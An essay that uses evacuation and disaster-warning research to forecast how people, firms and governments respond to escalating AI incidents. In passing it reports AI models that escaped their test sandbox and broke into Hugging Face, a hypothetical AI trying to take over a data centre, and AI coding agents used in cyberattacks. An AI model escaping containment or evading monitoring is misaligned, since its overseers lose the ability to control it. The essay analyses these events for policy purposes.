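# What evacuation research predicts about public response to escalating AI incidents

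## What evacuation research studies, and what an AI warning shot is

Evacuation research is the study of what people do when a hazard such as a hurricane, wildfire or volcano threatens the place where they live, including who leaves, how long they take, and how they differ from neighbours who stay. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have worked on it since at least the early 1960s. It bears on a current disagreement among people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) about whether, if AI incidents grow worse, people will act to prevent the next one or get used to them.

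The 2026 post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* supports the second answer. It argues that when harm rises in small steps, a society has no single moment at which to react, a pattern it calls "frog boiling". According to the post, it is quite plausible that no event will set off an adequate response. *Warning shots*, a post from August 2026, supports the first answer. It argues that concern has been spreading without any catastrophe, and that fairly harmless events, such as the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, can spread it further. Neither post argues from data on how warned people behave, though disaster researchers have decades of it.

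In 1999, a cyclone with winds of 155 mph killed 10,000 people in the Indian state of Odisha. In 2013, Cyclone Phailin hit the same area at 140 mph and killed 14, after the government had evacuated over a million people. Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017), in *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, attribute the difference mainly to the evacuation, though the second storm was also somewhat weaker.

### From the forecaster to the household

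A warning usually passes from a forecaster, who judges the hazard, to an official, who decides whether to tell people to leave, and then to households, which each decide whether to go. In the United States, NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, issues a hurricane watch 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds (39 mph and up) and a hurricane warning 36 hours before. It times the warning to these winds, rather than to the stronger hurricane-force winds, because preparing becomes difficult once they begin. During a warning, NOAA advises people to leave immediately if local officials tell them to. Local officials, not NOAA, therefore decide whether to issue an evacuation order, meaning an official instruction to leave an area, whether or not anyone enforces it.

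After that the message spreads unevenly. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes a warning network in which authorities broadcast to everyone at once while friends, relatives and co-workers pass on their own versions. Some people get several warnings, which may conflict, and some get none. The fastest channels, such as sirens, often carry the least information. Before a tornado in Saragosa, Texas, warnings broadcast on an English-language radio station missed the residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

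How much time people have for all this depends on the hazard. They have days before a hurricane, but may have only hours before a wildfire, or minutes if the wind turns.

Volcanoes are the difficult case, because the signs of trouble can last for months or years and often no eruption follows. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) reviewed reports on 228 volcanoes from January 2000 to July 2011. When unrest ended in an eruption, it lasted a median of two days at complex volcanoes (which have several vents or overlapping cones), about a month at stratovolcanoes (steep cones), about two months at large calderas, and almost five months at shield volcanoes (which are broad and gently sloping).

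Individual cases vary much more than the medians do. At Stromboli in July 2019, the ground began to tilt measurably only about 12 minutes before the eruption, according to *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions*, although the composition of the volcano's gas had been changing for 6 to 12 months. Mauna Loa in Hawaii had decades of intermittent unrest before its 2022 eruption, and *Triggering the 2022 eruption of Mauna Loa* reconstructs the final two-month run-up. *Ongoing multiparameter unrest at the Montagne Pelée volcano on Martinique* documents a volcano that by 2024 had been restless for five years without erupting. Phillipson and colleagues report that more than 70,000 people on Guadeloupe evacuated for about four months in 1976, during which the volcano produced steam explosions and then went quiet.

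*The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* (Syahbana, Kasbani and colleagues, 2019) gives the scientists' account of tracking the earthquakes, working out exclusion zones and advising the agencies that had to make decisions. The earthquakes peaked on 22 September 2017, with more than 800 in a day, and then became less frequent. The eruption began on 21 November, two months after the most alarming signs, and the delay caused problems for officials and more than 140,000 evacuees.

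### How researchers find out who left

Evacuation researchers mostly question people after a disaster. Thompson and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies in English that measured what predicts evacuation before a natural disaster. They searched three databases, then followed citations backwards and forwards, and found 83 articles published between 1961 and 2016. Of these, 53 dealt with a real disaster and 30 with one that respondents had to imagine.

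Of the 83 studies, 71 cover the United States and its territories, and nine other countries share the remaining 12. Fifty-nine are on hurricanes and cyclones, 14 on floods and mudslides, 5 on tsunamis, 3 on firestorms and 2 on volcanic eruptions. So a general statement about "evacuation behaviour" is, more often than not, about Americans and hurricanes, and it draws on almost no evidence from volcanic eruptions, the hazard with the longest and most ambiguous run-up. Some of this concentration reflects the search, since Thompson and colleagues excluded technical reports, book chapters and anything not in English, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

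Surveys taken after a disaster have two well-known weaknesses, imperfect memory and self-selection. Researchers reached people anywhere from four days to seven years after the disaster, and a family that got out easily may remember its original intentions differently from one that tried to leave and found the road closed. Only 50 of the 83 studies reported a response rate (the share of people approached who answered the survey). The average was about 57%, and the lowest was 1.5%. Only one research team followed up with a sample of the people who had not replied, and it found that they differed from those who had, both in who they were and in how they answered the main questions. Self-selection could bias most published figures for the share of residents who left, by an unknown amount.

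Studies that use hypothetical scenarios don't rely on people's memories. A researcher can describe the same storm to everyone, vary one detail, such as whether the evacuation order is mandatory, and compare the answers. But the answers are only stated intentions, and people may not do what they say they would. Thompson and colleagues found only one study that had checked. Kang and colleagues asked residents before Hurricane Lili what they expected to do, then returned afterward and found that 68% had behaved as they expected to. The sample was 51 people, drawn from a first survey that about a quarter of those approached had answered. Thompson and colleagues thought it premature to conclude anything.

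Mobile phone location records don't rely on what people remember or intend to do. They show when a device left and where it went, for far more people than researchers could interview. But not everyone carries a phone that shares its location, a trip to work can look like the start of an evacuation, and the records don't show why someone travelled. Thompson and colleagues included only studies based on people's own reports, so their count excludes phone-location studies.

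In a long interview, a researcher can learn why a family stayed, in the family's own words and order rather than a questionnaire's, but not how common that reason is. The review excluded such qualitative work because it has no explicit variables to test against each other. That is a fair rule for a statistical review, but it means the 83 studies are better evidence of who leaves than of what they were thinking. Very few of the studies measured anything psychological apart from perceived risk.

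### One household and the Protective Action Decision Model

Lindell and Perry built the Protective Action Decision Model from research on floods, eruptions, chemical accidents and other emergencies. They wanted to explain how cues and warnings shape people's beliefs about a threat and their options, and how those beliefs lead to action or inaction. A protective action is anything people do to reduce harm from a threat, such as leaving home. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, drew five research questions from the model when it reviewed over 120 articles to improve its public messages, according to the IAFC's *FEMA Released Research Findings to Improve Public Messaging for Evacuations and Sheltering-in-Place* (2021).

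Imagine a couple with two children and a dog, in a one-storey house near a beach in Florida, with a hurricane two days out.

**Cues and warnings.** Environmental cues are things the couple can see, hear or smell for themselves. Two days before a hurricane there may be none, and some hazards, such as ionizing radiation, never produce any. People give these cues a lot of weight. Carol Freeman, an analyst who worked on the FEMA review, told Scientific American that people would like to see the fire coming over the ridge before they act. Social cues come from watching others, such as the man next door loading his car. The warning is the alert on the father's phone.

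**Attention.** The alert can work only if the couple receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. They may miss it because the phone is in another room, or be distracted by a crying baby. They may not understand it if it gives a "Saffir-Simpson category", a term many people have never learned.

**Belief in the threat.** The information people have taken in reminds them of what they already believe about hurricanes, the ways to respond to one, and the officials giving the advice. Their beliefs about the officials include whether they are competent and honest, and whether protecting the family is the officials' job or the family's own. People then make their first real decision, which is whether the threat exists. They routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary.

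**Belief that the threat concerns them.** The couple can believe the forecast and still doubt that the sea will reach their street. Lindell and Perry treat this as a separate question, and note that residents sometimes have trouble working out whether they live in a risk area.

**Choice of action.** The couple get ideas for what to do from memory, from their neighbor, and from the warning, if it recommends an action. They weigh these against carrying on as usual. If they decide to leave, they need a plan with at least a destination, a route and a means of transport. They also have to decide whether they must go now. Leaving costs money and means missing a day's work, so people put it off, and hurricane evacuees have often waited until the last minute, when traffic and weather slow travel.

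**Obstacles.** Suppose a family decides to leave, but the mother is at work across the bay with the only car, and the motel won't take the dog. Families seldom leave until they are together or have at least agreed where to meet. When people don't do what they intended, Lindell and Perry mostly attribute it to obstacles like these.

Whenever the couple cannot answer a question, they stop to look for information. They put the television on, ring her sister or ask the man with the car. Researchers call the time people spend checking a warning with others and with other sources before they act milling, and the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes it as occurring with every type of hazard, warning technology and source. People mill more when a warning is vague. In a bad case, the family keeps checking until it is too late to leave. Panic is rare, and Lindell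 and Perry trace poor responses to inadequate information more often than to faulty thinking.

Few people go through every step in this order. A source with enough authority can get a family to leave without explaining why. The larger problem is that support for the model is uneven, as its makers admit. If the model is right, experience of past disasters should affect what people do only by changing their beliefs, such as how much risk they perceive. The few studies that tested this kind of chain found that beliefs explained only part of the effect. Lindell and Perry wrote that "it still is not entirely clear what motivates people to take protective action".

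Later work has not settled the question. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* reports surveys of 400 residents of a town beside petrochemical plants in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' views of the protective action itself, and of what other people and institutions expected, predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors, but perceived threat did not. The surveys measured intentions, which have the weakness already described, but the results fit Lindell and Perry's view that other beliefs sometimes matter more than fear of the hazard. *What drives household protective actions in an industrial crisis?* reports on 259 people around East Palestine, Ohio, where a train derailed in 2023. Households had no official warnings about contamination in the home. Environmental cues had a limited influence on what they did, while community engagement and a sense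 of whether the process was fair and open had a significant influence.

### AI incident, escalation, warning shot

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a case from 2025 and 2026 in which attackers used AI coding agents in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies that exposed large amounts of private data. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) limits "incident" to actual harm, which in the wording reproduced by beSpacific includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property or the environment. It classes potential harm as an "AI hazard". The OECD's "incident" therefore excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Including them suits a comparison with disasters, since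 residents also draw lessons from hurricanes that turned away.

Escalation here means a series of AI incidents in which the harm, or the harm that nearly happened, grows from one to the next. An example would be an AI agent wiping a company's files, another later shutting down a hospital's admissions, and a third cutting off a city's power. The disaster researchers Lindell and Perry use "escalating crisis" differently, to mean a single threat that draws nearer while there is time to prepare. They contrast it with the "continuing hazard" phase between incidents. A family that lives through three hurricanes in three years, each worse than the last, spends nearly all of that time in the continuing hazard phase.

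A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could move people to prevent a worse one. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of an AI system with human-level intelligence that tries to take over a data centre and fails before doing significant harm. It traces the term's use in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that usage varies. Some people count any AI-caused event that raises concern, while others count only those with disastrous consequences such as mass deaths, which would exclude the data centre example.

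The word "could" in the definition lets us ask whether people respond to warning shots. AISafety.info defines a warning shot as an event that does inspire greatly increased concern, which rules out any event people ignored. The essayist Gwern, quoted by a commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. On this view, one person's warning shot is another's minor, easily patched bug, since by definition nothing bad happened that time. That premise holds only for near misses, but people can disagree about what a harmful event means too. Forecasters therefore have to separate what happened from what the people who saw it took it to mean.

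## Deciding what counts as a response to an AI incident

In evacuation research, a response is fairly easy to define. Researchers report the share of people under an official warning who left before the storm arrived. AI incidents have no agreed measure like this, so two forecasters can agree on all the facts of an event and still give opposite accounts of the response to it.

Nuclear accidents raise the same problem of deciding what counts as a response. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area voluntarily, the US regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Governments signed no new treaty. Whether that was a strong response depends on whether the forecast was about households, regulators or treaties.

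### Five possible responses

After an AI incident, a person might stop using a product. A firm or hospital might withdraw a tool. Voters might demand rules, a developer might suspend a model, or a government might order a halt to one product or to the development of more capable AI in general. A worldwide halt would be slower and harder to arrange than cancelling a subscription because it needs the consent of governments that distrust each other.

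To forecast whether people will respond to an AI incident, the forecaster has to name an actor, an action and a deadline. For example, someone could later score the question of whether the developer will withdraw the model in at least one country within 30 days of an AI incident that kills someone. The action also has to be protective. A lawsuit or an apology may matter a great deal, but neither reduces the danger the way switching off the model does.

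In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compiled a rough record of past responses. They took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract and classify the responses that the articles reported. Of the 6,893 entries the model classified, 34–45% mentioned lawsuits, prosecutions or action by regulators, 30–43% an investigation, and 20–25% a restriction on the AI system or its use, depending on the database. Only 3–4% mentioned denial or avoidance by the responsible party.

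That 20–25% is not a response rate, because it excludes entries for which the model found no response. Journalists also report lawsuits more readily than quiet engineering fixes, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies did what they announced. Still, based on these figures, restricting an AI system after an incident seems fairly common.

One of their cases shows how much the answer depends on the wording of the question. In 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, revealed users' conversations and payment details. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, said it believed it had complied with the law, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring. A forecaster would score this as a yes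 if the question was whether a government would make a developer suspend a model, but as a no if it was whether a government would halt the development of more capable AI.

### Where the comparison with evacuation breaks down

A household with transport, money and an open road can save itself by leaving, without its neighbours' consent. Similarly, a hospital that stops using a faulty diagnostic tool makes its patients safer immediately, whatever other hospitals do. Restraining the development of dangerous AI is different because, if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, that developer loses money and everyone still faces the danger.

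Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this as a race between two players. The key step also holds in a much simpler version. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth V and the loser gets a smaller amount, S. Whoever deploys first causes a catastrophe with probability p, in which each player loses D. Deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD, and letting the rival deploy first is worth (1 − p)S − pD. The pD terms cancel, so the difference is (1 − p)(V − S), which is positive however large D is. A player who expects the rival to deploy therefore does better by deploying first.

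A warning shot that convinces both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought raises D but doesn't change their choices, so Tan concludes that warning shots will fail to slow the race. In his model, liability would slow it if it fell only on whoever deploys unsafely, because that cost, unlike D, doesn't cancel. An agreement to share the prize would also slow it by bringing S closer to V.

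The result depends on what each player expects of the other. Tan cites a contrary model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players can still choose whether to race. In that model, the alternative to deploying is that nobody deploys, which carries no risk of catastrophe. D therefore stays in the comparison, and a large enough D makes mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that the race has already begun. D also cancels only if p is the same whoever goes first, and a player who thought the rival more careful would have some reason to wait.

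On balance, the need for collective action makes a general halt much less likely than an evacuation. Some of the people in the race seem to see it as a shared problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the "tools" to slow down. A halt would be easier than an evacuation in one respect, because only a small number of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas the government of Odisha had to move over a million people before Cyclone Phailin.

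A storm also has a location, so forecasters can map the area at risk and officials can tell the people there to leave. AI is used in hospitals, banks and phones all over the world, so people can't escape the risk by moving, and there is no obvious group to alert. People can also easily regard an incident at another company as someone else's problem. The lack of a location makes ordinary people less likely to act, but it may make political leaders more likely to, because they can't move away from the risk either.

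AI incidents also differ from hurricanes because the hazard is a product that someone sells. Evacuating costs a family money, but suspending an AI model costs its developer revenue and takes away a service that its users like, so both developer and users have a motive to play down the danger or look for another remedy. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that within a week dozens of companies had formed an alliance to build open-source AI for cyber defence. Many of them had also urged the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They may be right, but restraint is less likely when companies that sell the hazard take part in a government's decision about how to respond to it, as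 they usually will.

The developer may be both the source of the danger and the one who warns of it. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". Unlike a weather agency facing a hurricane, a developer can switch off its own model, which makes fast containment more likely, provided that the developer notices the problem and wants to stop it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that casts doubt on the second condition. Two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the release on time.

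The developer's double role probably makes other people less likely to act. They have to judge whether the developer is admitting a failure or advertising a powerful product, much as households facing evacuation judge whether officials are honest. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

Accidents at chemical plants and on freight railways are a closer match to AI incidents than hurricanes are. The operator creates the hazard, earns money from it and may be the first to know when something goes wrong. Evacuation researchers have studied these accidents far less than hurricanes, but the studies that exist are probably a better guide to how people treat a warning from an AI company.

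Finally, evacuees expect to go home. A hurricane passes in a day or two, and even the 1976 evacuation of Guadeloupe ended after about four months. A halt to AI development has no clear point when the danger is over, so somebody would have to decide when to resume. That makes an open-ended halt less likely than an evacuation and harder to get than a temporary suspension like the one in Italy.

### Eight criteria for an effective warning shot

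*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the 2026 post that describes "frog boiling", lists eight criteria for an event that could lead a society to restrain AI. The case for expecting no adequate response rests largely on this list. The event must be likely to happen, and timely, meaning early enough for prevention to work. It must be visceral enough to make an impression, sudden enough that people experience it as a single moment, and unexpected enough to change their beliefs. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and it must produce a backlash against further AI development. A policy response must also be available, with advocates in a position to push for it.

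One of the post's test cases is a cyberattack that uses AI to disrupt critical infrastructure. Such an attack is likely, and could well come early enough to be useful. In 2015, before capable AI agents existed, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic disrupted a cyber operation carried out mostly by its own coding agent. Defenders who get early access to strong models may find and fix weaknesses first, which lowers the odds somewhat.

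How visceral an attack feels depends mostly on how much it disrupts daily life. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, led to queues and panic buying, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The attacks on Ukraine's grid were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security field.

Suddenness and surprise are less likely. Attacks may escalate gradually, and experts and film-makers have predicted worse attacks for years. To change people's minds, the next attack would have to do unusual damage or involve AI doing something that few people thought it could.

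AI's role is easier to establish in a cyberattack than in a pandemic, where investigators might never learn whether AI had helped to design the pathogen. The speed at which an attacker changes code may reveal that it is an AI agent, and the company that runs the model may discover the misuse. But identifying the AI can take time. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how Hugging Face reported its breach to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

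Backlash is the weakest point, because people who have lost their water supply to attackers armed with AI may well want AI to defend them. If the attackers work for a hostile state, people will direct their anger at that state. The alliance for defensive AI fits this prediction, and so does the American response to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Americans took the launch as a warning, and less than a year later Congress put large sums into education so that the country could catch up.

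The post leaves the eighth criterion out of its case studies because that criterion depends little on the event. Existing proposals include *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a deal that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. The response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster suggests that such groundwork matters. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within about five months, working through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty.

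The post concludes that nobody should wait for an effective warning shot, because one may never come. Its criteria are sensible, but it illustrates them with examples and does not test them against a sample of past crises. A long list can also make success look rarer than it is. If an event independently had a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all eight only about 6% of the time. In practice the criteria overlap, so the chance of meeting all eight would be higher. For example, an attack that killed thousands of people would be visceral, sudden and surprising.

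The post's backlash criterion also counts only restraint on AI development as a response. A country that secured every water utility after a cyberattack would have taken a great deal of protective action but still wouldn't meet the criterion. This definition is reasonable if the worry is human extinction. But backlash hardly matters for forecasting whether utilities will disconnect a faulty AI tool, and the post's pessimism doesn't apply to that question.

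### Whether to rely on warning shots

In the August 2026 post *Warning shots*, AI researcher Krueger argues that people compare AI with the wrong disasters. In most past cases, politicians could wait for a catastrophe before acting because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, perhaps with no smaller disaster first. Krueger expects leaders who realize this to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. The main precedent is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had seen one explode.

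That precedent supports only half of Krueger's argument. Governments that understood the bomb early hurried to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details. The players in Tan's model also race, even though they know a catastrophe would reach them. Evacuation research adds to the doubt, because many people stay home even when their own lives are at risk. Krueger's argument looks strongest where leaders can bargain, because a danger that neither side can escape gives both a reason to keep an agreement.

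A second dispute is about what an event means to the people who see it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, by the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system controlling intensive-care machines causes several thousand deaths. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped paying attention. She argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, can recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. Her own example is the release of ChatGPT, which led her to leave her job and start the group within months. Within two months of the release, about 100 million people had responded instead by using the product.

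Reactions to the Hugging Face breach fit this account. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, quote Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who took the breach as a warning not to make AI smarter. They also spoke to Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company and expected pressure for better testing and containment before release. Each drew a lesson that suited the work they were already doing. But the account is hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can blame any failed warning on too little preparation. Researchers could test it by asking the same people about AI before and after an incident.

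*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares's book, argues that an AI system weak enough to fail in public is not the most dangerous kind, so people may draw the wrong lesson from the failure. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, for example, AI companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The supplement points out that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19, even though many people suspected a laboratory leak.

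Its other precedent suggests the opposite. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if people in government were ready with one. These two hand-picked cases show that either outcome is possible, but not how likely each is. Krueger and the sceptics also disagree less than it first appears, since they all want people to start persuading governments now.

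### Matching AI actors to evacuation

Evacuation research can help more with forecasts about some actors than others. The ratings below are judgements based on the differences above.

| AI actor and action | Nearest evacuation counterpart | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops using a product | A household that leaves home | Moderate. The person avoids that product's errors, but not harm from other people's use of AI. |
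| A firm or hospital withdraws a tool | A household that leaves home | Fairly strong. It can act alone and gains safety at once, though it needs a substitute for the tool. |
| Voters demand rules | Residents who press for flood defences between storms | Weak. Evacuation studies measure who leaves, not who campaigns. |
| A developer suspends its own model | A chemical plant operator who shuts down and warns the neighbours | Moderate. Both create the hazard and profit from it, but the developer may have rivals who carry on. |
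| A government suspends one product | A local official who issues an evacuation order | Fairly strong. Both impose a visible cost to prevent an uncertain harm, within their own territory. |
| Governments halt the development of more capable AI | None close | Very weak. A halt needs rivals to agree, and has no obvious end. |

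## Estimating how many people will act on a warning

After naming an actor, an action and a deadline, a forecaster estimates the response rate, which is the share of warned people who take the protective action. Researchers have measured few response rates for AI incidents, but they have decades of measurements for hurricanes and have pooled those results several times.

### Who leaves before a hurricane

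Baker's 1991 review covered 15 studies of 12 hurricanes; the studies were carried out between 1960 and 1990. Baker concluded that people were more likely to leave if they lived on low-lying land near the water or in a mobile home, had heard from officials, felt personally at risk, faced a severe storm, or saw neighbours leaving and businesses closing. Official notices were the strongest predictor. Traits such as age and income mostly made no difference. Baker did not pool the results statistically, so the review doesn't show how much each factor matters.

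Huang (2014), in *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, estimated the size of these effects using 30 articles published between 1991 and 2012, which contained 35 studies of real storms and 11 of hypothetical ones. A later version, *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), covered 38 studies of real storms and 11 of hypothetical ones. It reached much the same conclusions and added that people in mobile homes are consistently more likely to evacuate.

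Some studies report correlations, some report odds ratios (which compare the odds of leaving in two groups), and some report only a test statistic. Huang converted them all into correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that knowing whether people heard a warning doesn't help predict whether they left, while 1 means that everyone who heard it left and everyone else stayed. By convention, .1 is small, .3 medium and .5 large. Huang then averaged the correlations, weighting each by its study's sample size. If a study of 100 people found .50 and a study of 400 found .30, the average would be (100 × .50 + 400 × .30) / 500 = .34.

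If half the people on a coast hear an official warning and half the population leaves, the correlation between hearing the warning and leaving, r, equals the difference between the two groups' evacuation rates. The rates are then 50% plus and minus r/2. Huang's pooled correlation for official warnings in real storms is .36, so 68% of warned people would leave, compared with 32% of the others. This example illustrates the size of the association but doesn't prove that the warning caused it.

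The table shows the same calculation for other predictors of evacuation in real storms, assuming that each predictor splits people into two equal groups, such as older and younger people.

| Predictor | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled | Rates if half leave overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving an official warning | .36 | .31 to .42 | 16 | 68% against 32% |
| Seeing peers leave | .32 | .24 to .40 | 8 | 66% against 34% |
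| Expecting death or injury | .22 | .11 to .32 | 6 | 61% against 39% |
| Living in a risk area | .17 | .09 to .24 | 18 | 58.5% against 41.5% |
| Being female | .08 | .01 to .14 | 21 | 54% against 46% |
| Greater storm intensity | .07 | .02 to .12 | 8 | 53.5% against 46.5% |
| Higher income | .01 | −.05 to .07 | 27 | 50.5% against 49.5% |
| Greater age | −.01 | −.08 to .06 | 22 | 49.5% against 50.5% |
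| Owning a home | −.10 | −.16 to −.04 | 24 | 45% against 55% |

The confidence intervals show how precisely the studies estimate the average effect, but a forecaster usually cares about one storm. Individual studies of official warnings found correlations from about zero to .64. Huang estimated that, allowing for chance, about 80% of the true effects lie between .16 and .57. In the half-and-half example, that range runs from 58% against 42% to 78.5% against 21.5%.

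The pooled figure of .36 is also odd. The seven studies that reported plain correlations average only .25, so the other nine, whose results Huang had to convert from regressions, must average about .43. Regressions adjust for other influences, which normally shrinks an effect, so one would expect the converted figures to be lower. The conversion may partly explain why they are higher. A cautious forecaster could use .25, which would mean 62.5% against 37.5%.

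The result for peers is more consistent, since all eight studies found that people who saw others leaving were more likely to leave. But neighbours live in the same place and get the same forecast, so they would often leave together even if nobody copied anybody. People who said they relied on peers for information were only slightly more likely to leave (.11). Relying on officials for information is likewise a weaker predictor than hearing an official warning. Across six studies, people who said they relied on the authorities for information were hardly more likely to leave than others (.02). People who trust officials as a source of news may therefore still stay at home until officials tell them to leave.

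Later work with phone data agrees with Huang on income. Anand (2024), in *Examination of Community Responses to Hurricane Evacuation Orders Using High-Fidelity Mobility Data*, compared richer and poorer neighbourhoods in 12 cases, each a hurricane in one state. Seven cases showed no significant difference, in four the richer neighbourhoods evacuated more, and in one the poorer neighbourhoods did. Redefining "high income" or redrawing the study area changed some of the results. A single study of one storm is therefore an unreliable guide to how income affects evacuation.

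The reviews disagree in a few places. Baker counted storm severity among the good predictors, while Huang found a correlation of only .07. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a meta-analysis led by Karaye, pooled 36 studies published between 1999 and 2018 and identified four factors: living in a mobile home, perceiving a high risk, being female and being Hispanic. Official warnings are not among them. The finding on Hispanic residents also differs from Huang's correlation of .00 across 12 studies.

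Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement. The 2021 analysis used random-effects models, which assume that the true effect varies from study to study. When results are as scattered as those for official warnings, these models give a wider margin of error, so even a sizable effect can fail to be statistically significant. The association for Hispanic residents also varied by region, so its average depends on which coasts the studies covered. The disagreement is a reason to doubt that .36, or any other single number, describes every storm, but it doesn't show that warnings don't matter.

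### How much of the effect the warning causes

Officials send warnings to the places in most danger, where many people would leave anyway. So some of the difference in evacuation rates between warned and unwarned people is due to the danger rather than the warning.

Karaye, Horney and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample*, show how much simple comparisons between groups can mislead. They surveyed US Gulf Coast residents online after the 2017 hurricane season, and 36% of the 2,557 who had been through a hurricane that year said they had evacuated. The rate was 48% among people who thought their flood risk was high and 22% among those who thought it was low. That 26-point gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences, including perceived risk from storm surge (seawater that the storm drives ashore). A 14-point gap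 between the youngest and oldest adults also disappeared. The gaps for surge risk and mobile homes remained, with the odds of leaving about five times as high for people who thought their surge risk was high as for those who thought it was low, and about three times as high in mobile homes as in single-family houses.

Anand tried to isolate the causal effect of evacuation orders. Twelve Florida counties issued mandatory orders before Hurricane Dorian in 2019, covering about 600,000 people. Anand used phone location data from 11,382 small census areas to work out what share of devices had left each area on each day. Anand then measured how much that share rose in areas after they were ordered to evacuate, and subtracted the rise over the same days in areas without an order. The difference, about 8 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the order.

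That is far less than the correlation suggests. According to WVTF's *UVA hopes to improve hurricane evacuation orders* (2024), a radio station's report on the same group's research, 20–30% of the people in the phone data left before Dorian, many of them before any order. If half of a population has been warned and 25% of the whole population leaves, a correlation of .36 implies that the share who leave is about 31 percentage points higher among warned people than unwarned people. A correlation of .25 implies a gap of about 22 points.

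The discrepancy arises partly because a survey compares people who remember hearing a warning with people who don't, while the phone data cover everyone in an area under an order, including those who never heard it. The phone data also come from only one storm, Dorian. And the method assumes that areas with and without orders would have seen the same rise in departures if no orders had been issued, which is doubtful if the areas under orders are closer to the sea. In that case, the true effect would be smaller than 8 points. Anand's figure is still a better guide than the correlation to what issuing an order achieves, though the correlation is more useful for guessing which people will have left.

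The kind of warning matters too. Huang's category of "official warning" covers everything from a hurricane watch to a mandatory order, which probably have different effects. *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) used phone data from eight southern US states to study 12 hurricanes between 2018 and 2023. It estimated how much people valued evacuating, based on where they went and how far they drove. They valued it nearly twice as much under a mandatory order as under a voluntary order or none. The study could not distinguish the response to voluntary orders from the response to no order in any demographic group, and it found no sign that National Weather Service alerts affected decisions to evacuate. However, its data are monthly totals, so it could have missed small or brief movements.

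If AI incidents work the same way, a regulator that advises hospitals to consider suspending a diagnostic tool should expect far fewer to suspend it than if it ordered them to. This is an inference from households to institutions, and hospitals have lawyers and insurers who may take mere advice more seriously than a family does. The comparison also applies only where the people who receive the warning are free to ignore it. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, ordinary users could not choose whether to comply.

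### Starting from a base rate

The 68% in the worked example depends on the assumption that half the population leaves. With P for the share of the population that leaves and w for the share that hears a warning, the general formula is:

difference between the two groups = r × √[P(1 − P) / (w(1 − w))]

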